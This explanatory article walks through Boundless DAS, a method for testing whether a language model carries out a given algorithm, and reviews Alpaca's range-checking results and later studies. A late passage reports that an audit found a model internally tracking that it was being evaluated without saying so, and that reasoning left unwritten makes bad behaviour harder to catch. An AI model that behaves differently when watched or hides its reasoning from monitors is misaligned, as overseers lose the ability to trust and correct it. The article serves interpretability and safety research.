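# Boundless DAS and the search for causal mechanisms in Alpaca

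## Testing whether a language model carries out a given algorithm

Boundless DAS is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and Noah Goodman introduced it in *Interpretability at Scale*, a paper at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and concluded that Alpaca checks whether a price lies in a range using two yes/no variables. Earlier tests had used small models that researchers trained for a single task, whereas Wu's team used Alpaca, a general instruction-following model, as released. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning the model from Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instruction-following demonstrations for under $600.

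Anyone who has a language model's weights can recompute every number inside the network as it answers a question. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, acknowledge this but point out that such an account gives a reader no understanding of the principles at work. Looking only at the answers doesn't help much either, because very different procedures can give the same answers. Wu's team wanted a short algorithm that a person can follow, plus evidence that the network's internal workings match it.

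### The Price Tagging task

The test case is a small problem called the Price Tagging task. The model receives an instruction to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.60 and 4.11 dollars, and otherwise to say no, followed by an amount such as 0.32 dollars. *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* (Wu, Du and Pimentel, 2023) shows the full prompt, which puts this text in Alpaca's standard template. The template begins with a sentence explaining that an instruction and an input follow, then has headed slots for the instruction, the input and the response.

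Amounts range from 0.00 to 9.99, and the two bounds are 2.50 to 7.50 apart. An amount drawn uniformly from the whole range therefore falls between the bounds a quarter to three quarters of the time, depending on how far apart they are. Alpaca gets about 85% of randomly drawn cases right.

The task looks simple, but Wu's team had trouble finding it. They needed a problem that had an intermediate step and that a public model of the time could solve. A one-sided question like "does it cost more than 2.50?" has no intermediate step. They tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several models, mostly without success.

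They then wrote down four algorithms that Alpaca might be using.

| Candidate | What it works out on the way | How it reaches the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | Combines this with a check of the upper bound at the last step |
| Left and Right Boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | "Yes" if both are true |
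| Mid-point Distance | How far the amount is from the middle of the bracket | Compares that distance with half the bracket's width |
| Bracket Identity | The two bounds, held together as one value | Checks the amount against both at the last step |

If the amount is 1.50 and the bracket runs from 2.50 to 7.50, the boundary algorithms give "No" because 1.50 is below 2.50. Mid-point Distance also gives "No" because 1.50 is 3.50 away from the middle of the bracket, which is more than half its width (2.50). All four algorithms solve the task on every input, so Alpaca's answers can't show which one it carries out. A network can also carry out more than one of them. Left Boundary is Left and Right Boundary without the second variable, so a network that carries out the latter also carries out the former.

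### Swapping one value between two inputs

The four candidates differ in what happens when somebody reaches in and changes a value halfway through. To make use of that, a researcher writes each one as a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules that fix each one's value from others. For Left and Right Boundary, call the lower bound $X$, the upper bound $Y$ and the amount $Z$. The rules are

$$L = [Z \ge X], \qquad R = [Z \le Y], \qquad \text{answer} = L \wedge R,$$

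where each bracket is true or false and the answer is "Yes" when both are true. A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are the numbers it computes, and its rules are the operations of its layers. Alpaca has 32 layers, and at each layer it holds a *representation* of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the form of 4,096 numbers.

In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the model on one input, the *base*, while fixing one variable to the value it takes on another input, the *source*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an algorithm that computes $x+y+z$ by first adding $x$ and $y$. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's gives $4+5+3=12$, which is not the correct sum for either input.

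The Price Tagging version, from Wu's paper, goes like this:

| Run | Amount | Bracket | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.50 | 2.50 to 7.50 | no | yes | No |
| Source | 9.50 | 3.50 to 8.50 | yes | no | No |
| Base, with the source's "above lower bound" | 1.50 | 2.50 to 7.50 | yes | yes | **Yes** |

Suppose the correct answer is "No" for both a base input, whose amount is below the lower bound, and a source input, whose amount is above the upper bound. A researcher suspects that some part of Alpaca's representation stores the "above lower bound" variable, and copies that part from the source run into the base run. Alpaca would still answer "No" if the part stored the final answer, since the source's answer is also "No", or if it stored nothing relevant. Alpaca would be expected to answer "Yes" if the part stores the lower-bound comparison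 but not the upper-bound one.

A single "Yes" could still be an accident, because disturbing the model might happen to push it towards that word. So the test uses many pairs, including some where the algorithm outputs "No". Wu, Du and Pimentel's code sorts the pairs into nine combinations by whether each amount falls below, inside or above its own bracket. When the lower-bound variable is swapped, the algorithm outputs "Yes" if the base amount is below or inside its bracket and the source amount is inside or above its own. The other five combinations give "No". The worked example's combination (base below, source above) is the only one where the algorithm's output differs from both original answers.

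### From one swap to a score

To run the swap on a network, the researcher has to choose a place. An *alignment* is a proposed match between a variable of the algorithm and a part of the network's representation, say certain numbers at layer 10 for one token. The procedure is then mechanical:

1. Run the network on the source and record the numbers at the chosen place.
2. Run it on the base, and overwrite the same place with the recorded numbers.
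3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the answer.
4. Perform the matching swap on the algorithm and see whether the two answers agree.

The numbers recorded at that place when the network reads the source are taken to represent the value that the algorithm's variable has on the source, so researchers don't have to decode them. If two inputs produced the same numbers but required different values of the variable, the alignment would be wrong. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, stresses that the values written into the network are ones it takes on for some input. Activation steering, where a researcher adds a chosen vector to the representation, doesn't guarantee this.

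When the network and the algorithm respond alike to every matched intervention, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network under that alignment. In symbols, write $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{A}$ for the algorithm and $\tau$ for the translation from network values to algorithm values. Then for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

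$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and intervening on the algorithm.

Real networks seldom meet this standard exactly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. An IIA of 1 means the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction on every swap tested. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA equals ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input, because the swap then changes nothing.

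An IIA of 0.5 or 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap that has no effect can score higher. The code by Wu, Du and Pimentel picks "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, then picks evenly among the combinations that lead to it. If a network solves the task perfectly and the swap is at a place that has no effect on its answer, the network will agree with the algorithm on half of the "Yes" pairs and four fifths of the "No" pairs, for an IIA of 0.65. Copying over the source's final answer also scores 0.65. Any claim about the lower-bound variable has to rest on how far the IIA exceeds 0.65.

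The older alternative is *probing*, where a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some fact from a model's representation. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no causal effect on the output. A probe that finds "above the lower bound" in Alpaca's representation would show that the information is present there, but not whether Alpaca uses it.

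### Variables that many neurons share

In the first experiments with interchange interventions on language models, researchers looked for each variable in a fixed place. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, considered 36 locations in BERT, an earlier, much smaller language model from Google. They picked the most promising location after some random trials and found four subsets of their data, of 37 to 98 examples each, on which BERT behaved like their algorithm. The 2021 paper used a harder inference task. A fine-tuned BERT reached 88% accuracy and partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the data, while a simpler network reached 46% and didn't match it even partly.

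Both studies assumed that a variable is stored in its own group of neurons (a neuron here is one of the numbers in a representation). There is little reason to expect this, because researchers have known since the 1980s that one neuron can help represent several concepts and that one concept can involve many neurons. A search that tries only whole neurons can therefore miss an algorithm that the model does carry out.

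Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should report true only when both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and it outputs true when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. It gets all four cases right. Does $h_1$ store the first input? Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping the first input should turn the base into (1, 1) and make the output true. But copying $h_1$ from the source gives $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which is false. The alignment fails.

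The two hidden neurons, however, are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation gives two new axes, the first equal to $x_1$ and the second equal to $x_2$. If we copy the value on the first new axis from the source and then rotate the result forward again, the sum is $0.60 + 1.28 - 1.8 = 0.08$, which counts as true. The network does carry out the algorithm, and the first test failed to detect it because it used the wrong axes.

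In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method in that paper, learns it. For a base representation $h_b$ and a source representation $h_s$, DAS computes

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot R\,h_b \; + \; m \odot R\,h_s\big).$$

Here $R$ is the *rotation*, an orthogonal change of axes, and $m$ is a list with a one for each axis to copy and a zero for each of the others. The copied axes form the variable's *subspace*. The network continues from $h^{*}$, and the algorithm determines the answer the network should give. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ over many pairs of inputs to make that answer more likely, while the network's weights stay frozen. An orthogonal rotation loses no information, so if no axes are copied, the network runs exactly as before.

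Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to recognize when two pairs of objects are alike, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They then tested for an algorithm with one yes/no variable per pair. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the older brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. DAS also reached 1.00 on a BERT model fine-tuned for an inference task, for an algorithm with one variable for negation and one for whether a word such as "taxi" entails another such as "car".

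In BERT, a second rotation split the entailment subspace almost perfectly into one part for the first word and one for the second, so the subspace stored the two words and no separate value for the relation between them. The same check on the small network found no such split, which is better evidence that it had computed equality itself. A network can therefore have a perfect IIA even if it stores the inputs to a variable and computes the variable's value later.

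With DAS, the researcher still had to set the size of the subspace by hand, and the size affects the result. In the small network, which has 16 hidden neurons, raising the size from 1 to 2 to 8 raised the IIA from 0.88 to 0.97 to 1.00. A subspace with too few axes misses part of the variable, while one with too many also includes information that isn't part of it. For example, if the researcher copies all of Alpaca's activations at the last token before it answers, the result of the source's other comparison is copied too, which turns the worked example's "Yes" back into "No".

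Boundless DAS learns the size of each variable's subspace along with the rotation, so there is no need to search over sizes. When a representation has only 16 neurons, one can try a few sizes and keep the best. A representation in Alpaca has 4,096 dimensions, so two variables with independent sizes allow more than eight million combinations, and each combination would need its own training run at every layer and token of interest.

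## Running Boundless DAS: the steps, the cost and the limits of scale

Running Boundless DAS requires a model with open weights, a task that the model does well, and at least one candidate algorithm. Task accuracy matters because the four Price Tagging algorithms are always correct. When Alpaca would get the base question wrong, its answer after a swap often differs from the algorithm's even if the alignment is correct, so IIA rarely rises far above task accuracy. Wu's team therefore restricted the gap between the two bounds, because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider brackets.

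Next, the researcher writes a short program that generates training examples. Each example consists of a base, a source, the variable to swap, and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. The program uses this answer as the label, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Because the labels depend on the algorithm, every hypothesis needs its own data and training runs. The worked example's pair has the label "Yes" under Left Boundary. Under Bracket Identity, the label is "No", because the swap moves the source's whole bracket to the base and 1.50 doesn't lie between 3.50 and 8.50.

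Then the researcher picks a layer and a token. Wu's team tried seven layers (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also tried the token just before the amount. Alpaca processes text from left to right, so at that token it can't yet have compared the amount with anything. A high IIA there would mean something was wrong with the test.

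### Learning where a subspace ends

In ordinary DAS, the mask is a list of ones and zeros that the researcher fixes in advance. Gradient descent can't learn such a list directly. Moving a boundary from 4.2 to 4.3 leaves the same axes on each side of it, so the output doesn't change and there is no slope to follow. Boundless DAS gets around this by giving the subspace soft edges. Number the rotated axes $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ The weight of axis $i$ in the mask for variable $j$ is

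$$M_{j,i} = \sigma\big((i-c_j)/\beta\big)\;\sigma\big((c_{j+1}-i)/\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $c_j$ and $c_{j+1}$ are the lower and upper boundaries of the variable's subspace. They can take any value between 0 and the number of dimensions (4,096 for Alpaca). The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first factor is close to 1 for axes well above the lower boundary and the second is close to 1 for axes well below the upper one. The *temperature* $\beta$ sets how gradual the boundaries are.

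Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 4. At temperature 1, axis 2 is two steps inside both of them and gets $\sigma(2)\cdot\sigma(2) = 0.88 \times 0.88$, or about 0.78. The same calculation for other axes and temperatures gives these weights:

| Temperature | Axis 2 | Axis 4 | Axis 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Axis 4 stays at about a half because it lies exactly on the boundary, but a learned boundary will almost never be a whole number.

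Training starts at a temperature of 50 and lowers it step by step to 0.1. A temperature of 50 blurs this tiny example completely, but Alpaca has thousands of axes, and the weight at an edge falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 220 of them. Moving the boundary a little changes the weight of every axis in that band, so gradient descent can widen or narrow the subspace to improve the result. However, soft edges mix the two inputs. If an axis has the value 3 on the base and 5 on the source, a weight of 0.78 produces 4.56, which the network might never compute on a real input. As the temperature falls, the mixing fades and the operation comes closer to a true swap.

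With several variables, the full operation on the representation is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(\big(1-\textstyle\sum_{j} M_j\big)\odot R\,h_b \;+\; \textstyle\sum_{j} M_j\odot R\,h_{s_j}\Big).$$

The symbols $h_b$ and $R$ mean the same as in the DAS formula, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists axis by axis. $M_j$ is the list of weights for variable $j$, and $h_{s_j}$ is the representation of the source that supplies that variable. On each axis, any weight not assigned to a variable goes to the base.

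The network then continues from $h^{*}$ to an answer. Call the algorithm's answer after the matching swap $y^{*}$, and let $p(y^{*} \mid h^{*})$ be the probability that the network assigns to it. Training minimizes the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(R, c) = \sum_{\text{examples}} -\log p\big(y^{*} \mid h^{*}\big)$$

over all the training examples. An example where the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation $R$ and the boundaries $c$. Alpaca's own weights stay frozen, so any improvement comes from a better choice of axes.

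For the final score, the researcher rounds every mask weight to 0 or 1 and measures IIA on pairs not used in training. A variable whose subspace has shrunk to zero dimensions has no alignment at that layer and token.

### Settings and cost

*Interpretability at Scale* gives the settings for Alpaca in enough detail to repeat the training:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 pairs, 3 epochs (complete passes) |
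| Optimizer | Adam, with an effective batch size of 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 for the rotation, 0.01 for the boundaries |
| Temperature | From 50 down to 0.1 over the whole training |
| Checks along the way | 200 separate pairs, every 200 steps; the best rotation is the one to keep |
| Final test | 1,000 held-out pairs |
| Rotation | 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million parameters |
| Time | About 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU |

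This comes to roughly 940 updates, which is a short training run, but the experiments require many runs. With seven layers and three random seeds, testing one hypothesis at one token takes 21 runs, or about 31 hours of GPU time. All the experiments together took about two weeks on 16 A100s.

For each layer and token, Wu's team reported the highest IIA from three seeds. Gradient descent can settle on a poor rotation when a better one exists, so taking the best result makes sense if the question is whether a good alignment exists. It also makes the published figures somewhat higher than a single run would typically give. Someone who repeats the study with one seed will probably miss a few of the alignments.

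### What scaled and what didn't

Wu's team say that Boundless DAS reduces the computation DAS needs from $O(n \times m)$ to $O(m)$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the representation and $m$ is the number of variables. That comparison covers only the search over subspace sizes, which Boundless DAS replaces with a single training run. The computation for that run still depends heavily on $n$, because the rotation has $n^2$ parameters. Every update also requires running the language model.

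The team removed some of the remaining difficulty by simplifying the problem. They gave every variable the same number of axes, so the method learned one size for Left and Right Boundary instead of two. Under that restriction, DAS would have had about 2,000 sizes to choose from, instead of the eight million combinations that independent sizes allow. They also used a single source per example, so no test combined the lower-bound comparison from one input with the upper-bound comparison from another while running the model on a third. Finally, each alignment covered one token, so the search could miss a variable that Alpaca spreads across several tokens.

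Whether the method works on a bigger problem depends largely on the size of the rotation:

| What the rotation covers | Dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One token in Alpaca | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| One token in BLOOM-176B | 14,336 | 205 million |
| Ten tokens together in Alpaca | 40,960 | 1.68 billion |

Wu's team estimated that Boundless DAS would work on BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, if one split the model across several GPUs and put the rotation on a single one, but they didn't report a run. Aligning a whole layer of Alpaca, with all its tokens together, wasn't feasible. Even ten tokens needed more memory than an A100 GPU had, because PyTorch, the software they used, keeps a matrix orthogonal by computing a matrix exponential, which requires storing several copies of the matrix. The rotation grows quadratically, so ten times as many dimensions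 means a hundred times as many parameters, which is enough to rule out long stretches of text. The blog post that accompanied the paper, Stanford NLP's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), mistakenly describes this growth as exponential.

Later experience suggests that the estimate for BLOOM was optimistic about what most groups can run. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained Boundless DAS on six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For models of 32 to 72 billion, they called a full search over layers computationally infeasible and used a method that needs less compute and no training. Their whole project took about 150 A100 hours, so a better-funded laboratory might have managed the full search. But even if the rotation fits in memory, every training step also has to run a very large model, and the search has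 to repeat this at many layers.

Before training Boundless DAS, a person still has to find a suitable task and guess which algorithm the model might be using. Stanford NLP acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many applications, where nobody knows the algorithm in advance, and suggest that future systems could search for candidate algorithms automatically. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the right algorithm may be missing from the list, or the model may represent a variable nonlinearly, so that no rotation can line it up with a set of axes.

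### Later studies with DAS and Boundless DAS

Wu's team released their code through pyvene, an open-source library for intervening on PyTorch models. Trinley and colleagues used pyvene to study how a model chooses pronouns, with nearly the same settings that Wu's team used for Alpaca, including the temperature range. A typical prompt refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to fill in the technician's pronoun. The model could retrieve the pronoun the text gave the technician, rely on a stereotype about technicians, or repeat the most recent pronoun.

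In each of the six models, the search found a layer where each of these three mechanisms reached an IIA of at least 0.60. Google's Gemma-2-9B reached 1.00 for both retrieval and repetition. So the test didn't eliminate any of the hypotheses. To check whether the three subspaces were different, Trinley and colleagues tested the rotation they had learned for one mechanism on data designed to isolate another. The repetition subspace was distinct from the other two, but the retrieval and stereotype subspaces overlapped so much that they behaved like one.

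The same paper also reports that the three mechanisms together account for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. The percentage expresses how similar the pronoun probabilities predicted by a separate statistical model are to the real ones. The team fitted that model to the results of swapping entire representations without any learned rotation, so the figure doesn't measure how well Boundless DAS did.

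*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, by Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), is closer in subject to the Price Tagging task. They asked models questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" and used DAS with a fixed 512 axes per variable. Their main hypothesis has one variable for the difference between the two numbers and one for the difference between the two units, both on a logarithmic scale. Here, the number difference is about +1.96 in favour of 110 cm and the unit difference is −2, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

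Sasaki and colleagues found that on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, this hypothesis had a higher IIA than every alternative they tried, at all the layers they reported. One alternative was that the model first converts both quantities to a common scale. They also took the two variables from two different sources at once, which Wu's team hadn't done. They repeated the test with other subspace sizes and saw the same pattern.

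They conclude that the model relies on rough cues and doesn't convert units exactly. The DAS result alone can't establish this, because adding the two differences always gives the correct answer, so a model that compared the quantities perfectly could use the same two variables. The evidence for rough cues comes from a regression on the model's preferences. For near ties, the true margin between the quantities explained only 2% of the variation, while two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%.

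Some researchers use a single axis instead of learning how many to use. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) does this for sentences in which a word such as "who" stands in for something missing later on, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does it for grammar across languages. In a model as wide as Alpaca, a single axis has 4,096 parameters, while the full rotation has 16.8 million. The training in *Filling in the Mechanisms* takes only 80 steps with 25 examples each, which makes it practical to cover many layers and positions. However, one axis may capture only part of a variable, as happened in the small equality network.

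Trinley and colleagues chose DAS because it had performed best among methods for locating a variable in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, is also an author of the benchmark.

### Tools that start without a hypothesis

Every version of DAS tests a hypothesis that somebody already has, while some other tools are meant to generate hypotheses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such tool, from Anthropic. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a representation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the representation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the representation closely,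 so the description has to contain as much of the information as possible.

A user of this tool doesn't need to propose an algorithm or generate pairs of inputs. Anthropic used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in an evaluation, although its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward accurate or even readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

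Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its priorities in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, and now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading what they write. Boundless DAS is poorly suited to monitoring for such behaviour, since each new question needs a hypothesis, a dataset and hours of training. However, it does provide a causal test, which neither a written description nor a probe provides.

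## What was found in Alpaca and how well it held up

Wu's team searched about 90 combinations of layer and token for each of the four algorithms. The table shows the highest IIA in that search, using the best of three seeds for each combination, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Highest IIA | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
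| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Both boundary algorithms reach Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85, and the other two stay well below it. The baselines differ because a swap is supposed to change the answer more often under some algorithms than others.

The baseline of 0.50 may be too low, which would overstate the boundary algorithms' gains. With the mix of pairs in the later code, a swap that does nothing scores 0.65 on a network that never makes mistakes. For a network that is right 85% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly, the score is $0.65 \times 0.85 + 0.35 \times 0.15 \approx 0.61$. Against that baseline, Left Boundary gains 0.29 instead of 0.40. The effect is still large, and the sampling error with 1,000 test pairs is only about 0.01.

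Left Boundary scores higher than Alpaca's own accuracy because, Wu's team explain, a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state. Suppose the base amount is 2.60, the bracket runs from 2.50 to 7.50, and Alpaca wrongly treats 2.60 as below the lower bound. Without the swap, it answers "No". If the source amount is clearly above its own lower bound, the swap replaces the wrong value with the right one, and Alpaca answers "Yes", as the algorithm predicts.

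The low score for Bracket Identity is evidence against the idea that a single token, at or after the amount, carries the whole bracket forward for a comparison at the last step. The search didn't cover the tokens before the amount, which include the bounds, so Alpaca could still store the bracket there and use it when it processes the amount.

The first author has since repeated the Left Boundary result in a public tutorial, *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023). A single run of about 23 minutes, trained on 8,000 pairs instead of 20,000, got an IIA of 0.96 on 1,000 test pairs. Both this and the task accuracy of 0.92 are higher than in the paper, so the two IIA scores aren't directly comparable. But the rerun shows that the result doesn't depend on picking the best of three seeds.

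### Where the variables are and how wide they are

IIA for the boundary variables is high around layer 10 at token 75. Counting back from the end of the 82-token prompt, token 75 should be the line break after the word "dollars", so Alpaca has read the whole amount by then. IIA is lower on the tokens of the amount. It drops again at tokens 76 to 79, which Wu's team call "bridging tokens", and then rises in later layers at the end of the prompt. They conclude that Alpaca has finished both comparisons around token 75 and later copies the results to the final token, where it produces its answer. The copying can skip the tokens in between because attention lets a later token read directly from any earlier one.

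The layer numbers are approximate because the search tried only every fifth layer. Earlier versions of the paper listed the layers in reverse order, so the layer 10 result appears at layer 20 in those versions.

To test which value Alpaca uses when the same variable is in two places, Wu, Du and Pimentel gave tokens 75 and 80 contradictory values for the lower-bound comparison at layer 15. They report that the model relies on the earlier token, but warn that this needs more tests. Their result is hard to reconcile with Wu's tutorial, which changed only token 80. Token 75 still held the value from the base input, yet Alpaca gave the answer predicted from the new value at token 80 in 96% of cases. Token order therefore can't fully explain which value Alpaca uses.

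Wu's team also looked at the size of the subspaces in a sample of 100 runs. They write that each variable needed only 5–10% of the representation in the successful runs, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 axes. However, according to the caption of the plot behind this claim, a width of 1 means half of the representation. If the team read 5–10% straight off that scale, the true range is about 100 to 200 axes. It is unclear from the text which range is correct, so "100 to 400" is the safest to cite.

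Either range is large for one yes/no value, which a single axis could hold in principle. The extra axes might hold a graded value, such as how far the amount is above the bound, or they might be unnecessary. The code in Wu's tutorial also adds a penalty for wide subspaces to the training loss, which is missing from the formula in the paper. If the published runs also used it, the final width is a compromise between accuracy and the penalty, and a stronger penalty might have produced a narrower subspace. A penalty would also explain why boundaries shrank to zero in the unsuccessful runs, since the cross-entropy loss alone doesn't push them to shrink when a swap has no effect on the answer.

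### How good the evidence is for two yes/no variables

*Interpretability at Scale* states in its abstract that Alpaca implements a causal model with two boolean (true/false) variables. Left Boundary, which has one variable, scored higher than Left and Right Boundary, which has two (0.90 against 0.86). This doesn't contradict the claim, because a network that implements Left and Right Boundary also implements Left Boundary. Wu's team attributed the difference to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once.

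The evidence for the upper-bound variable is weaker. The team didn't test an algorithm with only that variable, and the 0.86 score covers swaps of both variables. If the swaps were split evenly and the lower-bound swaps still scored 0.90, the upper-bound swaps would have scored about 0.82. That is well above the baseline, but anyone repeating the study should report the two scores separately.

A further problem follows from the task itself; this is an inference from how the task works, and the paper doesn't discuss it. An amount can be below the bracket, inside it or above it. It can't be below the lower bound and above the upper bound at once, so on real prompts the two variables are never both false:

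| Amount | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the bracket | no | yes | No |
| Inside the bracket | yes | yes | Yes |
| Above the bracket | yes | no | No |
| Impossible on a real prompt | no | no | No |

A swap can create the impossible state, in which both variables are false. This happens when the base amount is above its bracket, the source amount is below its own, and the researcher copies the lower-bound variable. In the later code, this occurs in a tenth of the pairs. The algorithm predicts "No" for this state, but no real prompt produces it. These pairs also provide very little evidence, because the base and source answers are both "No", so Alpaca would agree with the algorithm even if the swap did nothing.

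Since there are only three possible states, Alpaca could instead keep one variable with the values "below", "inside" and "above". Copying that variable would always give the source's answer, while copying only the lower-bound comparison sometimes gives a different one. If the source is above its bracket and the base is below or inside its own, the three-way copy gives "No" and the lower-bound copy gives "Yes". If the source is inside its bracket and the base is above its own, the three-way copy gives "Yes" and the lower-bound copy gives "No". These pairs make up 35% of the later code's data, so a subspace that copied the whole three-way position would score about 0.65 even on a perfect network. The observed 0.90 is therefore good evidence that Alpaca can combine one comparison from the source with the other from the base.

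IIA is weaker evidence that the values are strictly true or false. It depends only on the final answer, and after a swap, a subspace that stored the distance from the bound would usually give the same answer as one that stored true or false.

### What happened when the prompts changed

An alignment might work only for the kind of prompt it was trained on, so Wu's team ran several checks. For each check, they also measured how well the scores across layers and tokens correlated with those from the main experiment. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

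| Check | Algorithm | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 | Left Boundary | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New bracket, 2.51 to 5.51 | Left Boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant prefixes | Left and Right Boundary | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True/False" for "Yes/No" | Left and Right Boundary | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only inputs Alpaca gets right | Left and Right Boundary | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
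| Only inputs Alpaca gets wrong | Left and Right Boundary | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The team trained a new rotation on prompts that all had the bracket 5.49 to 8.49, then froze it and tested it on prompts with the bracket 2.51 to 5.51. If the subspace had only encoded whether an amount was above 5.49, the IIA would have dropped, because an amount like 4.00 is below that threshold but above the new lower bound. The IIA didn't drop at all. However, both brackets are about 3 dollars wide, so the check doesn't test a change in width.

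For the prefixes, the team asked GPT-4 for short random sentences, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap," and put twenty of them in front of the instruction. This moves the whole task later in the prompt, so the alignment can't depend on a token's absolute position. The IIA fell by only 0.03 from the main result.

The "True/False" check is the most informative of these because it separates the variables from the words of the answer. A subspace that only made the word "Yes" more likely would help little when the correct word is "True". The best IIA was again 0.83. Transfer was worse at the final token in the last three layers tested, and excluding those positions raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. It makes sense that the alignment breaks down there, since Alpaca is by then producing a particular word.

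Restricting the test to inputs that Alpaca gets right raises the IIA only from 0.86 to 0.88. In the main experiment, Alpaca's ordinary mistakes could explain why the IIA is no higher than 0.86, since the model is right only 85% of the time. When every answer is right before the swap, the natural ceiling is 1.00, so those mistakes can't explain the 12% of swaps that still go wrong. The alignment may be slightly off, or Alpaca may do something on those inputs that the algorithm leaves out.

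On inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, where its task accuracy is zero, the IIA is 0.71. Wu's team suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. The result supports their suggestion, but less strongly than a comparison with zero implies, because swaps that did nothing would also score above zero. Alpaca would keep its wrong answer, which matches the algorithm's output whenever the swap was supposed to change the answer. With the later code's mix of pairs, that happens about 35% of the time.

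These variations are small. Every prompt asks whether a dollar amount with two decimals lies between two bounds, and the instruction's wording changes only in the prefixes and answer words. The team didn't test whether the subspace also works for ages, dates or temperatures, or for a question worded differently. The results support a mechanism for this family of prompts but leave open whether Alpaca has a general procedure for checking ranges.

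### Random rotations and a random model

The particular axes found in training matter, because copying a few hundred random axes at the right token works less well at changing Alpaca's answer. When Wu's team kept the learned subspace sizes but used random rotations, the IIA for Left and Right Boundary at layer 10 and token 75 fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

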